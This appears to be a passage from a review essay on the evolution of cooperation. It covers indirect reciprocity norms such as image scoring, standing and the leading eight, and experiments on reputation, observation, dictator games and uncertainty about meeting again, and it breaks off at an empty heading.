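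They simulated 100 players with b = 1 and c = 0.1, and drew 125 pairs in each generation, so each player took part in only 2.5 encounters on average. Players who earned more left more offspring. In one run, after 166 generations, every player had the strategy k = 0, which helps newcomers and anyone who has helped at least as often as they have refused. When the simulation also allowed occasional mutations, cooperation came and went in endless cycles. In a population where nearly everyone deserves help, players who help indiscriminately do almost as well as those who check scores, so their numbers can drift upwards. Defectors then exploit them, and score-checkers eventually drive the defectors out.

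Image scoring has a problem when Ann, who has a good record, meets Dev, who never helps. Under her action rule, she should refuse him. But observers count only whether she helped, so her score drops just as his did when he refused people for no reason. If Ben is certain to learn of this and refuses her, with b = 3 and c = 1 Ann has saved 1 and lost 3. She would do better to help Dev, and if everybody reasons like Ann, Dev keeps receiving help without ever giving it. Clark and colleagues raise essentially the same objection to first-order records, which list only a player's own actions.

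Honest mistakes make cooperation under image scoring even harder to sustain. Suppose there are only two standings, so that a person is good if she helped last time and bad otherwise, and 2% of intended help fails by accident. Anyone who meets a bad person refuses to help and becomes bad herself, so the share of good people shrinks by 2% every round and halves after about 34 rounds. *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* reports that later theorists also doubted that image scoring stabilises cooperation once people sometimes fail to give the help they intended.

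The economist Robert Sugden had already described a better rule, called standing, in 1986. A person loses her good standing only by refusing to help someone in good standing, so Ann can refuse Dev and keep hers. With the same 2% accident rate, about 98% of people are in good standing at any time.

### The leading eight

In 2004 and 2006, Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa checked every rule of this kind of a certain complexity. Their assessment rules could depend on what the donor did, the recipient's standing and the donor's own previous standing, which gives eight possible situations and 2⁸ = 256 rules. An action rule has to cover four combinations of standings, so there are 16 action rules and 4,096 pairs of assessment and action rules. Only eight pairs, known as the leading eight and numbered L1 to L8, both kept cooperation high and resisted every alternative way of acting. Glynatsi, Hilbe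 and Murase (2025), in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, have since characterised every stable norm for populations that agree on everyone's standing, and their conditions reproduce the same eight.

The eight rules assign the same standing in five of the eight situations. Whatever the donor's previous standing, helping a good person earns a good standing and refusing one earns a bad standing, and a good person who refuses a bad one stays good. The other three situations can go either way, which gives 2³ = 8 combinations, all of which work. The table shows the donor's resulting standing.

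| Rule | Good donor refuses a bad person | Bad donor refuses a bad person | Good donor helps a bad person | Bad donor helps a bad person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | bad | bad | good | good |
| L1 (standing) | good | bad | good | good |
| L2 (consistent standing) | good | bad | bad | good |
| L3 (simple standing) | good | good | good | good |
| L4 | good | good | good | bad |
| L5 | good | good | bad | good |
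| L6 (stern judging) | good | good | bad | bad |
| L7 (staying) | good | bad | good | bad |
| L8 (judging) | good | bad | bad | bad |

The first column separates all eight norms from image scoring. Their action rules are also nearly identical. Everyone helps good recipients, and good donors refuse bad ones. The only difference is that under L1 and L2, a bad donor makes amends by helping even a bad recipient.

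Condemning those who help a bad person, as L2, L5, L6 and L8 do, guards against the drift that Nowak and Sigmund found. If all help earns approval, people who help without checking anyone's standing lose almost nothing, and once they are common, defectors can exploit them.

Peña, Garcia and Handfield (2026), in *Cooperation thrives when moral judgment matches moral conduct*, searched a much larger set of rules by letting observers consider the partner's action as well. They tested all 1,048,576 resulting combinations of assessment and action rules in prisoner's dilemmas, snowdrift games and stag hunts (games in which each player does best by matching the other). In the most stable cooperative combinations, observers approve of exactly the behaviour that the action rule prescribes between people who follow it. Among the leading eight, only L2 and L6 have this property. L1 lacks it because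 a good donor is supposed to refuse a bad person, yet observers also approve of her if she helps.

When errors are very rare, L2 is the only one of the eight that remains stable in every one of these games. L6 (stern judging) fails in some snowdrift games because it requires two bad people to defect when they meet. With payoffs of T = 7, R = 6, S = 4 and P = 0, each earns 0 by defecting, regains good standing, and earns 6 in the next round. A newcomer who tries to make amends by cooperating earns 4, stays bad because observers disapprove, and earns another 4 in the next round before she recovers. Her total is 8 against their 6, so such newcomers can spread. L2 avoids this problem because everyone already makes amends. L6 resists these newcomers in the donation game, where cooperating with a defector earns less than mutual defection.

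### When people judge for themselves

All of this assumes that everyone agrees on each person's reputation. *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* (Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) dropped that assumption. In its model, each person keeps a private list of who is good and who is bad, sees other people's acts with probability q, and sometimes mistakes help for a refusal, or the reverse.

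Suppose Ann wrongly believes that Dev is bad. She refuses to help him, which is correct given her belief. Ben thinks Dev is good, so when he sees Ann refuse, he judges her to be bad. Later he refuses to help Ann, and Cara, who still thinks Ann is good, judges Ben to be bad. Ann's mistake has damaged both her reputation and Ben's, even though everyone followed the same rule.

Stern judging is especially vulnerable. Two observers who see the same act but disagree about the recipient always reach opposite verdicts on the donor, so their disagreement spreads from one person to another. If everyone watches every act but misperceives 5% of them, two people who start in full agreement give the same verdict 90.5% of the time after one round, 83% after two and 56% after ten. Their agreement approaches 50%, the level expected by chance. Under L1 or L3, opinions can converge again because all observers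 approve of help, whoever receives it.

Hilbe and colleagues then simulated 50 players who imitated whoever was earning more, with b = 5, c = 1, q = 0.9 and 5% misperception. In each simulation, players could follow one of the leading eight rules, help everyone or help no one. When the rule was L3, L4, L5 or L6, they followed it less than 1% of the time and nearly always ended up defecting. These four rules give a good standing to a bad person who refuses to help another bad person, so defectors can earn good reputations by refusing each other. In a population with equal numbers of defectors, unconditional helpers and rule-followers, the rule-followers regarded between 31% and 50% of the defectors as good. Players followed L8 half the time, but those who did came to regard everyone as bad and never helped. They followed L1 for 30% of the time and L7 for 24%, in cycles much like those of image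 scoring.

L2 did far better, at 89%, but average cooperation with it rarely exceeded 65%. A population that follows L2 always recovers from a single disagreement, but slowly, and more errors occur before it does. L2 may also be less secure than the 89% suggests, because in further simulations, strategies that differed from it in a single entry could sometimes invade.

### Forgiveness, finer scores and shared verdicts

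In repeated games between two people, forgiving an occasional defection repairs the damage that mistakes do. In *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity*, Schmid, Shati and colleagues (2021) tested whether generosity also does this when people decide whom to help by reputation. Their players could be generous in judging, by sometimes calling a person good when the rule said bad, or in acting, by sometimes helping a person they were supposed to refuse.

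Generosity in judging never helped. When L1 competed with the two unconditional strategies, the population consisted of defectors 65.8% of the time without any generosity and 78.6% of the time with generous judging. Generosity in acting made little difference to L1 (defectors 67.0% of the time) and improved cooperation only under L7, where it worked best to help about 8% of the time when the rule required refusal. L7's share then rose from 24.3% to 27.4%, but defectors were still in the majority.

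The two kinds of generosity differ because others can see help but not a private pardon. If Ann forgives Dev, she will think badly of Ben for refusing him, even though the rule requires Ben to refuse, and so her forgiveness adds to the disagreement. If she helps Dev openly, everyone watching can judge the same act. But she still loses c, and under several of the leading eight she also risks her own standing by helping someone others consider bad.

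Image scoring has no such second penalty, because all help earns credit. Image-scorers can keep cooperation stable by helping bad people with the right probability. Takahashi's equilibrium in the previous section relies on the same kind of balance, and both are fragile for the same reason.

Another proposal, from *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information*, is to replace the two standings with finer scores. One misperception would then move Ann's opinion of Dev by a step instead of flipping it from good to bad.

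Sharing verdicts is the most powerful remedy in these models. If one observer judges every act by stern judging, announces each verdict to everyone, and gets 5% of them wrong, then 95% of people are in good standing at any time and receive help. Someone the observer wrongly condemns can recover with her next act, because everybody agrees on what she ought to do. If verdicts are private and the error rate is the same, standings under stern judging end up random, so people get help about half the time and defectors do as well as anyone.

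A central authority could supply such verdicts, and gossip can partly do the same. Hilbe and colleagues suggest that norms which fail under private judgement may sustain full cooperation when people discuss what they have seen. Schmid and colleagues regard fully private and fully public judgement as two extremes, with real societies somewhere between. That seems right, and it makes the collapse in the simulations a worst case. It leaves open how much gossip is enough and what happens when some of it is false.

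### Standing in groups

Many dilemmas involve more than two people, so a person must decide how to treat a group whose members have mixed reputations. In *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) extended the leading eight to public goods games, concentrating on groups of three. Each member can contribute 1, and the total is multiplied by a factor r. The model assumes that everyone agrees on everyone's standing.

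Wei and colleagues looked for combinations of assessment and action rules that were both cooperative and stable, with error rates of 2%. They found 656 at r = 2. At r = 1.1, where the group gains very little from contributing, 128 remained, and these also kept earnings above 90% of what perfect cooperation would bring. All 128 follow the principle "all good, help; one bad, halt". Members must contribute when both partners are good, and a good member withholds her contribution when exactly one partner is bad.

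Players stop cooperating when even one of their two partners is bad, although the good partner loses out too, because a defector who invades a mostly good population will almost always be the only bad member of her group. If 5% of the population is bad, a player meets exactly one bad partner 9.5% of the time and two bad partners 0.25% of the time. A rule that withheld cooperation only when both partners were bad would hardly ever punish the defector. Because groups with two bad partners are so rare, the 128 rules can differ freely on how to treat them.

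In groups, 12 of the 128 combinations have a tipping point. Cooperation recovers from setbacks if the share of good people starts above that point, but nearly everyone ends up bad if it starts below. The two-player models don't have this danger, because the share of good people settles at the same level wherever it starts.

A simplified calculation shows how this happens. Suppose a bad person can regain good standing only by contributing in a group with two good partners. Good people who follow the rule keep their standing, except that observers wrongly condemn 5% of acts. If g is the share of good people, then each round 0.05g of the population loses good standing through false verdicts, and 0.95(1 − g)g² regains it by contributing. These amounts are equal at g = 0.94 and g = 0.06. A population with 10% good people climbs to 94%, while one with 5% sinks towards zero, because a bad person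 there has only a 1 in 400 chance of drawing two good partners.

The collapse is also hard to reverse. If observers wrongly condemn more than 20% of acts, good standing disappears altogether. Lowering the error rate to 5% afterwards doesn't restore it, because by then the population is below the tipping point. Wei and colleagues, who also tested language models as judges, conclude that people in bad standing need a realistic way to regain good standing even when good partners are scarce, and that false accusations need to be limited. They found a tipping point only when wrongful condemnations were much more common than wrongful approvals. Some undeserved approval helps a population recover, though it also makes defectors harder to spot.

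### What people do in the laboratory

People reward strangers for having helped others. Milinski (2016), in *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions*, reviews the main experiments, several of them his own. In 2000 he and Claus Wedekind had eight groups of ten Swiss students play a helping game under pseudonyms. In each of six rounds, every student was a donor once and a recipient once. Helping cost the donor 2 francs and gave the recipient 4, and the donor could see all of the recipient's earlier decisions. The experimenters told the students that direct reciprocity was impossible. In seven of the eight groups, recipients who got money had a higher average image score than those who got none.

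People also seem to cooperate to earn this kind of reward. In another experiment, groups of six alternated between a public goods game and a helping game, keeping the same pseudonyms. Players who gave nothing in the public goods game received less help afterwards, and contributions stayed high for 16 rounds. When the experimenters announced that only public goods rounds would follow, contributions collapsed.

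Neither result shows which assessment rule people use, since someone who has often helped looks good under almost any of them. Milinski and colleagues designed an experiment in 2001 to separate image scoring from standing. They put one secretly instructed player, who always refused to help, into each of 23 groups with six ordinary participants. Under both rules, people should refuse to help this player, but refusing him counts against them only under image scoring, so the experiment could test the rules by how others then treated the people who refused.

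Participants penalised these justified refusals almost as often as image scoring predicts, and much more often than standing predicts. People who had refused the uncooperative player also refused others less often, as if to repair their scores. They would have had no reason to do so if they expected others to excuse them. In 12 of the groups, participants received information about the standing of their recipients' earlier partners as well as the recipients' own choices, but this made no obvious difference.

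So people appeared to use the rule that theorists had rejected. Milinski's explanation is that judging by standing requires too much information. To judge whether a refusal was justified, a donor has to know the standing of the person refused, which may depend on an earlier refusal, and so on. A donor who has seen 90% of all acts has only a 59% chance of having seen every act in a chain of five. Missing a few acts matters less with image scores, because someone with a score of +15 still looks good. But this can't directly explain the result, because participants in this experiment had watched every earlier encounter. Milinski suggests that judging by standing failed too often in the past, which is plausible but hard to test.

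Whether people always ignore context is also unsettled. Hilbe and colleagues cite later experiments in which more sophisticated rules best described some participants, while others always helped or never did. *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* notes that standard models assume everyone shares one norm, although experiments find that norms vary from person to person. If Ben keeps image scores and Cara follows standing, they will disagree about Ann when she refuses Dev, even if both saw what happened.

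## Choice of partners, and what happens when nobody is watching

In most of the reputation models above, people meet at random, and Ben can reward Ann's good record only by giving up c to help her. Outside the models, people usually have some choice about whom they deal with, which biologists call partner choice. If Ben wants to share a workshop with someone who won't cheat him, he may choose Ann because he once saw her help a stranger. He gives up nothing by choosing her, and she benefits from having helped even if the stranger never returns the favor.

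### Helping in order to be chosen

Suppose two partners help each other for ten rounds, with b = 3 and c = 1, so that each gains 20 in total. Ann then benefits on average from giving up 1 to help someone if doing so raises her chance of finding such a partner by more than five percentage points.

Partner choice also avoids the flaw in image scoring, where Ann damages her own record by refusing to help Dev. Ben can avoid Dev by working with someone else, and nobody will think worse of him. *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity* starts from that flaw and proposes that partner choice makes reputation work.

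If several people want to work with Ben, Ann has to look more generous than her rivals, so helping can become competitive. When Pat Barclay and Robb Willer tested this in 2007, participants gave more if an onlooker could later choose one of them as a partner, and onlookers tended to choose the most generous. Onlookers also trusted generosity less when people had more to gain from faking it. Generosity can also hurt the giver socially, which is the subject of the review *No good deed goes unpunished*. One likely reason is that a very generous person makes others look stingy by comparison.

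Raihani and Bshary describe a second benefit of helping strangers. Ann finds out which of them help back, and she can keep dealing with those. In the example above, she comes out ahead if more than one stranger in twenty becomes a partner. She would not come out ahead this way in an anonymous laboratory game, because no partnership can follow.

*Cooperating to show that you care* uses a two-stage model to explain why Ben should take Ann's help as evidence that she is trustworthy. Ann can first help Ben, and Ben then decides whether to trust her. Suppose both get 0 if he doesn't. If he trusts her and she reciprocates, each gets 2, and if she betrays him, she gets 3 and he gets −1. Some people have a stake in Ben's welfare, perhaps because they depend on him, and value each unit he receives at half a unit of their own. For them, reciprocating is worth 2 + 1 = 3 and betraying him is worth 3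 − 0.5 = 2.5, so they reciprocate, while people without a stake betray him.

Suppose the first act of help takes 4 from the helper and gives Ben 5, and that earning his trust is worth 3 to her. A cheat, who has no stake in Ben's welfare, would lose 4 to gain 3, so she doesn't help. Someone with a stake also counts half of Ben's benefit, 2.5, as her own gain. She gains 5.5 in total, so she helps, and Ben can trust whoever helps him. If helping took only 2, cheats would help too, and Ben couldn't tell whom to trust. Holding a door open takes so little effort that a cheat would do it, so seeing Ann do it isn't a good reason for Ben to lend her a large sum.

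In the signalling model of *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules*, patient people contribute to a shared project and later repay the trust that this earns them. The conditions for equilibrium don't depend on the project's benefit to the group, so people would make the same sacrifices if the project were useless, as they do in some displays of loyalty. Signalling therefore explains why people bear costs in front of an audience better than it explains why they bear them to help others.

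### Helping without counting the cost

People often admire help more when the helper didn't first work out what she might lose by helping. Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak (2015) explain this in *Cooperate without looking* with a game in which one player, before deciding whether to cooperate, can check how tempting it is to betray the other.

Suppose Ann earns 1 in every round that she cooperates with Ben, and their relationship continues with probability 0.8 after each round, so it is worth 5 to her on average. Betraying him would end it. Betrayal would bring her 2 in 90% of rounds and 12 in the other 10%. If she checks the amount each time, she'll betray him when it is 12, because 12 is more than 5. If she never checks, betrayal is worth 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 12 = 3 on average, so she does better by cooperating.

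Ben also earns 1 when Ann cooperates, but he loses 20 if she betrays him. With a partner who always checks, he loses an average of 1.1 a round. So if he sees Ann check and expects her to keep doing it, he is better off leaving. Ann knows this, so she doesn't check. The relationship is worth 5 to her, while checking would earn her at most 3 on average, because Ben would then leave.

Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness*, tested the idea in two experiments. In one, people chose whether to see the exact cost of helping before they decided, and in the other, the experimenters measured how long people took to decide. In both, people were more likely to help without calculating when others could observe how they decided. Observers trusted uncalculating helpers more, and those helpers were in fact more trustworthy.

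A much larger replication found weaker support for the part about observers. Engeler and Raihani (2024), in *Acting without considering personal costs signals trustworthiness in helpers but not punishers*, recruited 13,073 people in Britain for five online experiments. In the one closest to the original, each helper had 10p and learned that somebody had just lost 10p to a cheat. She could give the victim 15p. This would cost her between 0p and 10p, and she could check the exact cost before deciding (it was always 5p). An observer then decided how much of another 10p to entrust to her. The experimenters tripled that amount, and the helper chose what share to send back.

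People were less likely to check the cost of helping when an observer could see whether they had checked (69%) than when the observer couldn't (78%). Not checking was a real sign of trustworthiness, since helpers who hadn't checked returned 48.7% of the money entrusted to them, compared with 43.5% for those who had.

Observers hardly acted on whether a helper had checked the cost. They sent 63.4% of their money to helpers who hadn't checked and 60.6% to those who had, a difference that wasn't statistically significant overall but was larger, and just significant, among people who understood the rules well. Even after tripling, the extra money came to less than a penny. People were also less likely to check the cost of punishing a cheat when someone could see them (54% against 67%), although observers trusted punishers no more for not checking. People may simply dislike looking calculating,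 whether or not it loses them money in that situation.

Observers seem to care whether generosity was planned. In *Natural and Strategic Generosity as Signals of Trustworthiness*, Gambetta and Przepiorka (2014) had people choose a generous or a mean split of some money before a trust game. Only some knew beforehand that the game was coming and that their choice might matter in it. Generous participants who hadn't known, and who couldn't lie about their choice later, won more trust than those whose generosity might have been strategic or invented. Mean participants lied about their choice when they could, then betrayed the people who trusted them.

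### Sincere dispositions and fakes

Robert Frank proposed a more general version of this argument in *Passions within Reason* (1988), building on Thomas Schelling's work on commitment. Suppose Ben can keep 10 or hand it to Ann, in which case it triples to 30 and she decides how much to return. If Ann cares only about money, she'll keep all 30. Ben foresees this and keeps his 10, so Ann gets nothing. If she would feel too guilty to keep more than half, and Ben knows this, he hands the money over and each of them ends up with 15. Her guilt costs her the 15 she returns, but she still ends up with more than she would have without it, because Ben would then have kept his money.

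Unlike ordinary reciprocity, commitment benefits Ann even if she and Ben never meet again, because her disposition changes what Ben does before she acts. She can gain even when Ben has no choice of partner, and she gains more when he can choose between her and someone less scrupulous.

But someone who only looked prone to guilt would do better still. If Ben recognises a share h of sincere people as sincere and mistakes a share f of pretenders for sincere, a sincere person earns 15h on average, while a pretender, who keeps everything, earns 30f. Sincerity pays better only if h is more than twice f. Ben should trust people who look sincere only if at least two thirds of them are, because otherwise he does better by keeping his 10. If pretenders become common, he stops trusting or looks more closely, and pretending pays less. Evolutionary theorists who have taken up Frank's idea expect this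 contest between sincere people, pretenders and those who try to tell them apart never to reach a stable balance.

Commitment can evolve even if people recognize it imperfectly, as long as they are sometimes right and pretenders don't fool them too often. Frank pointed to emotional expressions that are hard to produce at will, such as blushing, as one clue. The experimental evidence comes mainly from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, both get nothing. Boris van Leeuwen and colleagues reported in 2018 that people shown photographs taken before such a game could guess better than chance who had rejected an unfair offer. Past conduct is another clue. When Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher let proposers see what responders had accepted from others, responders held out for more, evidently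 to look tough. But responders without a reputation to build also rejected some low offers, which suggests that the toughness was partly real.

Promises can help too. In an experiment by Tore Ellingsen and Magnus Johannesson (2004), one player could invest 60 kronor, which became 100, and the other then proposed how to divide the 100. More people invested when the second player could promise a fair division, and those who made promises kept them.

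The ultimatum game also shows that committed people need not be nice. A person known to reject low offers gets better ones, and an extortionist profits in the same way from a reputation for carrying out threats. Commitment explains why someone might stick to a course of action that no longer serves their interests, but that course is generous only in some games.

These accounts make different predictions about anonymous one-shot games. People who help only to impress others should stop when nobody can find out, while people with a sincere disposition to help should still do so in private, at least to some extent. But all reputational accounts imply that people cooperate less when they are observed less, because some will be generous only for show.

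### Names on a sign-up sheet

*Powering up with indirect reciprocity in a large-scale field experiment* (Yoeli, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) tested that prediction with a Californian electricity company. The company wanted customers to let it turn down their air conditioners remotely when demand was dangerously high. Volunteers accepted some discomfort, while everyone on the grid benefited from a lower risk of blackouts. The researchers wrote to residents of 15 housing associations and posted sign-up sheets in shared areas, usually next to the mailboxes. On some sheets, residents signed up with their name and flat number, so neighbours could see who had joined. On others, they gave only a code that didn't identify them.

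| Residents | Signed up, codes only | Signed up, names shown |
|---|---|---|
| All who received the main letter | 3.0% | 8.8% |
| In apartment buildings | 4.8% | 11.4% |
| In houses | 2.4% | 3.8% |
| Owners | 2.4% | 9.9% |
| Renters | 4.5% | 5.9% |
| A further group, whose letter did not mention the public benefit | 6.1% | 8.6% |

Showing names almost tripled participation among the 1,408 people who received the main letter. The company's previous policy, a $25 payment, raised participation by an estimated 0.9 percentage points. The effect of names was more than six times as large according to the figures in the main text, but just over four times as large according to the abstract. If the effect of payments grew in proportion to their size, the company would have had to offer $174 to match the effect of names.

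Names mattered most where neighbours were likely to keep meeting. They had a clear effect in apartment buildings and among owners, but no significant effect in houses or among renters. This is consistent with people protecting their reputations, but the sheets were also easier to see in apartment buildings, and owners and renters differ in many ways. When Yoeli and colleagues controlled for several of those differences, including ethnicity and past electricity use, the pattern became stronger.

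The last row of the table is less convincing. Yoeli and colleagues reasoned that neighbours would disapprove of someone for not joining only if they saw the programme as a public good, so names should matter less when the letter left that out. Names did have a smaller effect after that letter, though the difference between the two letters fell short of the usual standard of significance. But the sign-up rate on the named sheets was nearly the same after either letter. The effect was smaller because the anonymous rate was twice as high when the letter did not appeal to the public benefit, and reputation doesn't obviously explain that.

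Observation can affect behaviour even when the observer is a stranger on the telephone. Rogers, Ternovski and Yoeli (2016), in *Potential follow-up increases private contributions to public goods*, divided 770,946 people into three groups before the 2010 US elections. Turnout was 40.88% among those who received no letter, 41.36% among those who received a letter encouraging them to vote, and 41.60% among those whose letter also warned that someone might call afterwards to ask about their experience. The warning added only about a quarter of a percentage point, but this was half the effect of the letter alone, and the warning cost almost nothing to include. It may have worked partly because some people wanted to avoid an awkward conversation.

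Both experiments show that people care about what others think of them, but a reputational explanation needs more than that. *Helping in humans and other animals* objects that this concern isn't the same as indirect reciprocity, which also requires others to reward people with good reputations. The electricity study didn't measure whether neighbours treated volunteers any better.

The effect in California is also unusually large. *Does observability affect prosociality?*, a meta-analysis, found a small positive effect of observation, which varied a good deal with the circumstances.

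### Hiding choices from the experimenter

Laboratory experimenters can go further and set up a study so that even they can't tell what each person chose. They have mostly done this with the dictator game, in which one player receives some money and decides how much, if any, to give to another, who has no say. It is simpler than a prisoner's dilemma because the giver doesn't have to guess what anyone else will do. In laboratory versions, almost two thirds of people give something, and the average gift is about 28% of the money, according to *Winking and Mizer (2013) on a Field Experiment with the Dictator Game* (2016).

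Elizabeth Hoffman, Kevin McCabe, Vernon Smith and Keith Shachat introduced a double-blind version of the dictator game in 1994. Each giver took an unmarked envelope to a private spot, removed as many of the ten $1 bills as she wanted, and replaced them with slips of paper to keep the envelope equally thick. A few envelopes had contained only paper from the start, so an envelope without money didn't prove that the giver had taken it. 64% of people gave nothing, and about 8% gave $4 or more. In a 1996 follow-up, Hoffman, McCabe and Smith relaxed the secrecy step by step, and people gave more.

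Secrecy may not be the only reason for the drop, because an elaborate procedure for hiding people's choices could itself suggest that the experimenter expects them to keep the money. Other laboratories have had different results, and Bolton, Katok and Zwick, in *Dictator game giving*, found no evidence that hiding choices from the experimenter reduced giving. In another set of experiments, many fewer people gave once they could also take money from the other player, so some gifts in the ordinary game may come from people who feel that they have been asked to give.

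### When people don't know it is an experiment

People who know they are in a study know that a researcher will look at the results, even if the results are anonymous. In 2013, Jeffrey Winking and Nicholas Mizer avoided this problem by testing people at bus stops in Las Vegas without telling them they were in a study. *Are All Dictator Game Results Artifacts?* describes how one assistant stood near the stop, busy with a phone call. A second approached someone waiting alone, said he was late for a ride to the airport, and offered her $20 in casino chips that he had no time to cash. In one version, he added that she could share the chips with the person on the phone.

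Nobody shared in either version. Winking and Mizer also openly asked people at bus stops to take part in a study. These people divided $20 in chips between an envelope marked "KEEP" and one marked "GIVE", with fake chips to disguise the amounts. *Are all dictator game results artifacts* quotes the procedure in detail. The participants gave about as much as people usually do in a laboratory, even though they were anonymous.

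This is strong evidence that taking part in a study changes what people do, but it doesn't show which features of the study are responsible. Guido Biele, a reader of Decision Science News, objected that a laboratory game makes the chance to share far more explicit and presents the recipient as a fellow participant who also turned up. Two envelopes, one marked "GIVE", make it obvious that giving is an option. A stranger talking on the phone has no particular claim to a gift that somebody else has just handed over, and it would be rather odd to walk up to him with casino chips.

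By contrast, Stoop (2012) ran a dictator game with people who didn't know they were being studied, and reported in *From the Lab to the Field* that they were very generous.

The largest study of this sort used lost wallets. Alain Cohn, Michel André Maréchal and colleagues (2019) had assistants hand in more than 17,000 wallets at banks, hotels, police stations and similar places in 355 cities across 40 countries. Each assistant told the employee at the desk that he had found the wallet in the street, then left. The wallets were transparent and held business cards with the owner's email address. Employees wrote to the owner about 40% of the wallets without money and 51% of those containing about $13. In the United States, Britain and Poland, where the researchers also tried about $94, the rates were 46% with no money, 61% with the smaller sum and 72% with the larger one.

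Employees were most likely to report the fullest wallets, though a selfish employee with no fear of discovery should have been least likely to. Fear of discovery could explain part of this, since the person who handed in the wallet had seen the employee's face and more money might mean a more determined owner. But Cohn and colleagues found no sign that security cameras or the presence of other people accounted for it. Employees were also more likely to report a wallet that contained a key, which is valuable to its owner and useless to anyone else, so some of them evidently cared about the owner. To explain the effect of money, which the employee could also use, the researchers suggested that people don't want to see themselves as thieves. Keeping a wallet with $94 in it feels more like stealing than keeping one with some business cards.

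That may also explain why the wallet and casino-chip studies had different results. The employees were holding someone else's property, while the people at the bus stop had received the chips as a gift.

### Pictures of eyes

If people are very sensitive to being watched, even a hint of it might make them more generous. Kevin Haley and Daniel Fessler reported in 2005 that 88% of people gave something in a dictator game when the computer screen displayed a pair of stylised eyes, compared with 55% when it didn't. A year later, Melissa Bateson, Daniel Nettle and Gilbert Roberts put a picture above the honesty box in a university coffee room, alternating between eyes and flowers each week. People paid almost three times as much for their drinks in the weeks with eyes.

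These results seemed to explain why people cooperate in anonymous games. If part of the mind reacts to anything resembling a face, a participant who knows she is alone might still behave as though somebody were watching. As late as 2016, Rogers and colleagues cited the pictures as evidence that people manage their reputations by intuition.

The effect on generosity did not hold up in two meta-analyses that Stefanie Northover and colleagues published in 2017. They found no overall effect of artificial eyes on how much people gave or on whether they gave at all. *Does observability affect prosociality?* reported a small effect of merely suggesting an audience, but it included cues other than eyes, such as having people complete sentences about being in public, and some studies that Northover and colleagues had left out. Keith Dear and colleagues (2019) found, from a modest number of experiments,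 that pictures of eyes reduced antisocial behaviour such as littering and theft by about a third. Eyes may deter people from breaking rules without making them more generous.

Real observers still affect whether people cooperate, as the electricity study shows. But one popular argument no longer supports the idea that anonymous participants cooperate because something in the room makes them feel watched.

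### Doubt and self-image

People seem less likely to give to strangers when their choices are hidden, but some still do. In the double-blind dictator game, about a third of people gave something, compared with nearly two thirds in ordinary versions. The studies used different people and instructions, so these figures are not reliable estimates of how many givers are sincere and how many are strategic.

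The people who gave in secret may have doubted that it was secret. Psychologists often deceive their participants, and Engeler and Raihani recruited only people who had agreed to take part in studies involving deception. If someone thinks there is a 5% chance that others will find out what she did, and that a reputation for meanness would cost her $100, she has reason to give as much as $5. Such doubt is hard to rule out, but it can't easily explain the wallet results, where the employees who would have lost most by being honest were the most honest.

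Another possibility is that people want to think well of themselves, even when nobody else is watching. Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Xi Kuang tested this in 2007 with a dictator game in which people chose between $6 for themselves with $1 for the other player, and $5 each. When people knew both payoffs, 74% chose the equal split. In a second version, taking $6 was as likely to leave the other player with $5 as with $1, and people could click a button to find out which, at no cost. No one else would learn whether they had clicked. Even so, 44% didn't click, and selfish choices were much more common than in the first version.

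Those people seem to have wanted to avoid knowingly doing harm, and not clicking let them take the $6 without feeling that they had. If they had simply cared about the other player, they would have wanted to know, and caring only about money would have given them no reason to choose the equal split in the first version. Jordan and colleagues' uncalculating helpers also declined free information, but it was about the cost to themselves, so ignoring it made them look generous.

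Caring about self-image makes people behave better in private than caring about reputation would, but it also gives them ways to cheat. Frank's argument may partly explain why people have this motive even though acting on it in private costs them money. Someone who would be ashamed to cheat in private is a safer partner than someone who only fears being caught, provided others can tell the two apart.

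## Uncertainty about meeting again

A participant in an experiment may doubt that her choice is secret, or that she will never meet the other player again. Outside the laboratory, the second doubt is often reasonable. *An independent replication* (Delton and Krasnow, 2014) describes a tired traveller who refuses to share a scarce taxi at the airport. The next day he goes to a job interview and finds that the man he turned away is the head of the department. He loses the job because he refused to give up a little comfort.

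Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011), in *Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity*, used this kind of case to explain one-shot cooperation. Someone who meets a stranger can make two mistakes. She may wrongly expect to meet the stranger again, and waste one act of help. Or she may wrongly expect not to, and refuse to help. If the stranger responds by refusing her from then on, she loses everything the relationship would have brought. Guarding against one mistake means making the other more often, so she should lean towards helping, because she loses less when that is the mistake. Raihani and Bshary compare this to a meerkat that flees at every alarm call, because running from nothing is much less harmful than ignoring a real predator.

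Delton and colleagues argue that natural selection for ordinary direct reciprocity would produce people who help even when they are fairly sure they won't meet the recipient again.

### How likely another meeting has to be

Suppose Ann meets Ben, and p is the chance that this is the first of a series of meetings, which would last n rounds on average. Ann can defect throughout or play tit-for-tat, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying Ben's previous move. Ben has the same two options, and s is the chance that he cooperates in the first round.

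Compared with defecting, tit-for-tat always costs Ann c in the first round, because Ben's opening move doesn't depend on hers. It brings her something in return only if Ben plays tit-for-tat as well and they do meet again. In that case she earns b − c in each of the n − 1 later rounds, when she would otherwise have earned nothing. Tit-for-tat is therefore better when

p · s · (n − 1)(b − c) > c.

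With b = 3, c = 1 and n = 10, the later rounds are worth 18 to Ann. If Ben is certain to open by cooperating, she should help whenever p is above 1/18, or 5.6%. If he is equally likely to cooperate or defect, p must be above 11.1%. In either case, Ann can be 85% sure that she will never see Ben again and still expect to do better by helping him.

The formula also shows that the argument assumes some people already open by cooperating. If nobody else does, s is 0 and helping never brings a net benefit, however likely another meeting is. Delton and Krasnow accept this, and say they set out to explain why people who already reciprocate also help in single encounters, not how reciprocity began. They add that the main advocates of rival theories also assume that people evolved to reciprocate.

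### The simulations

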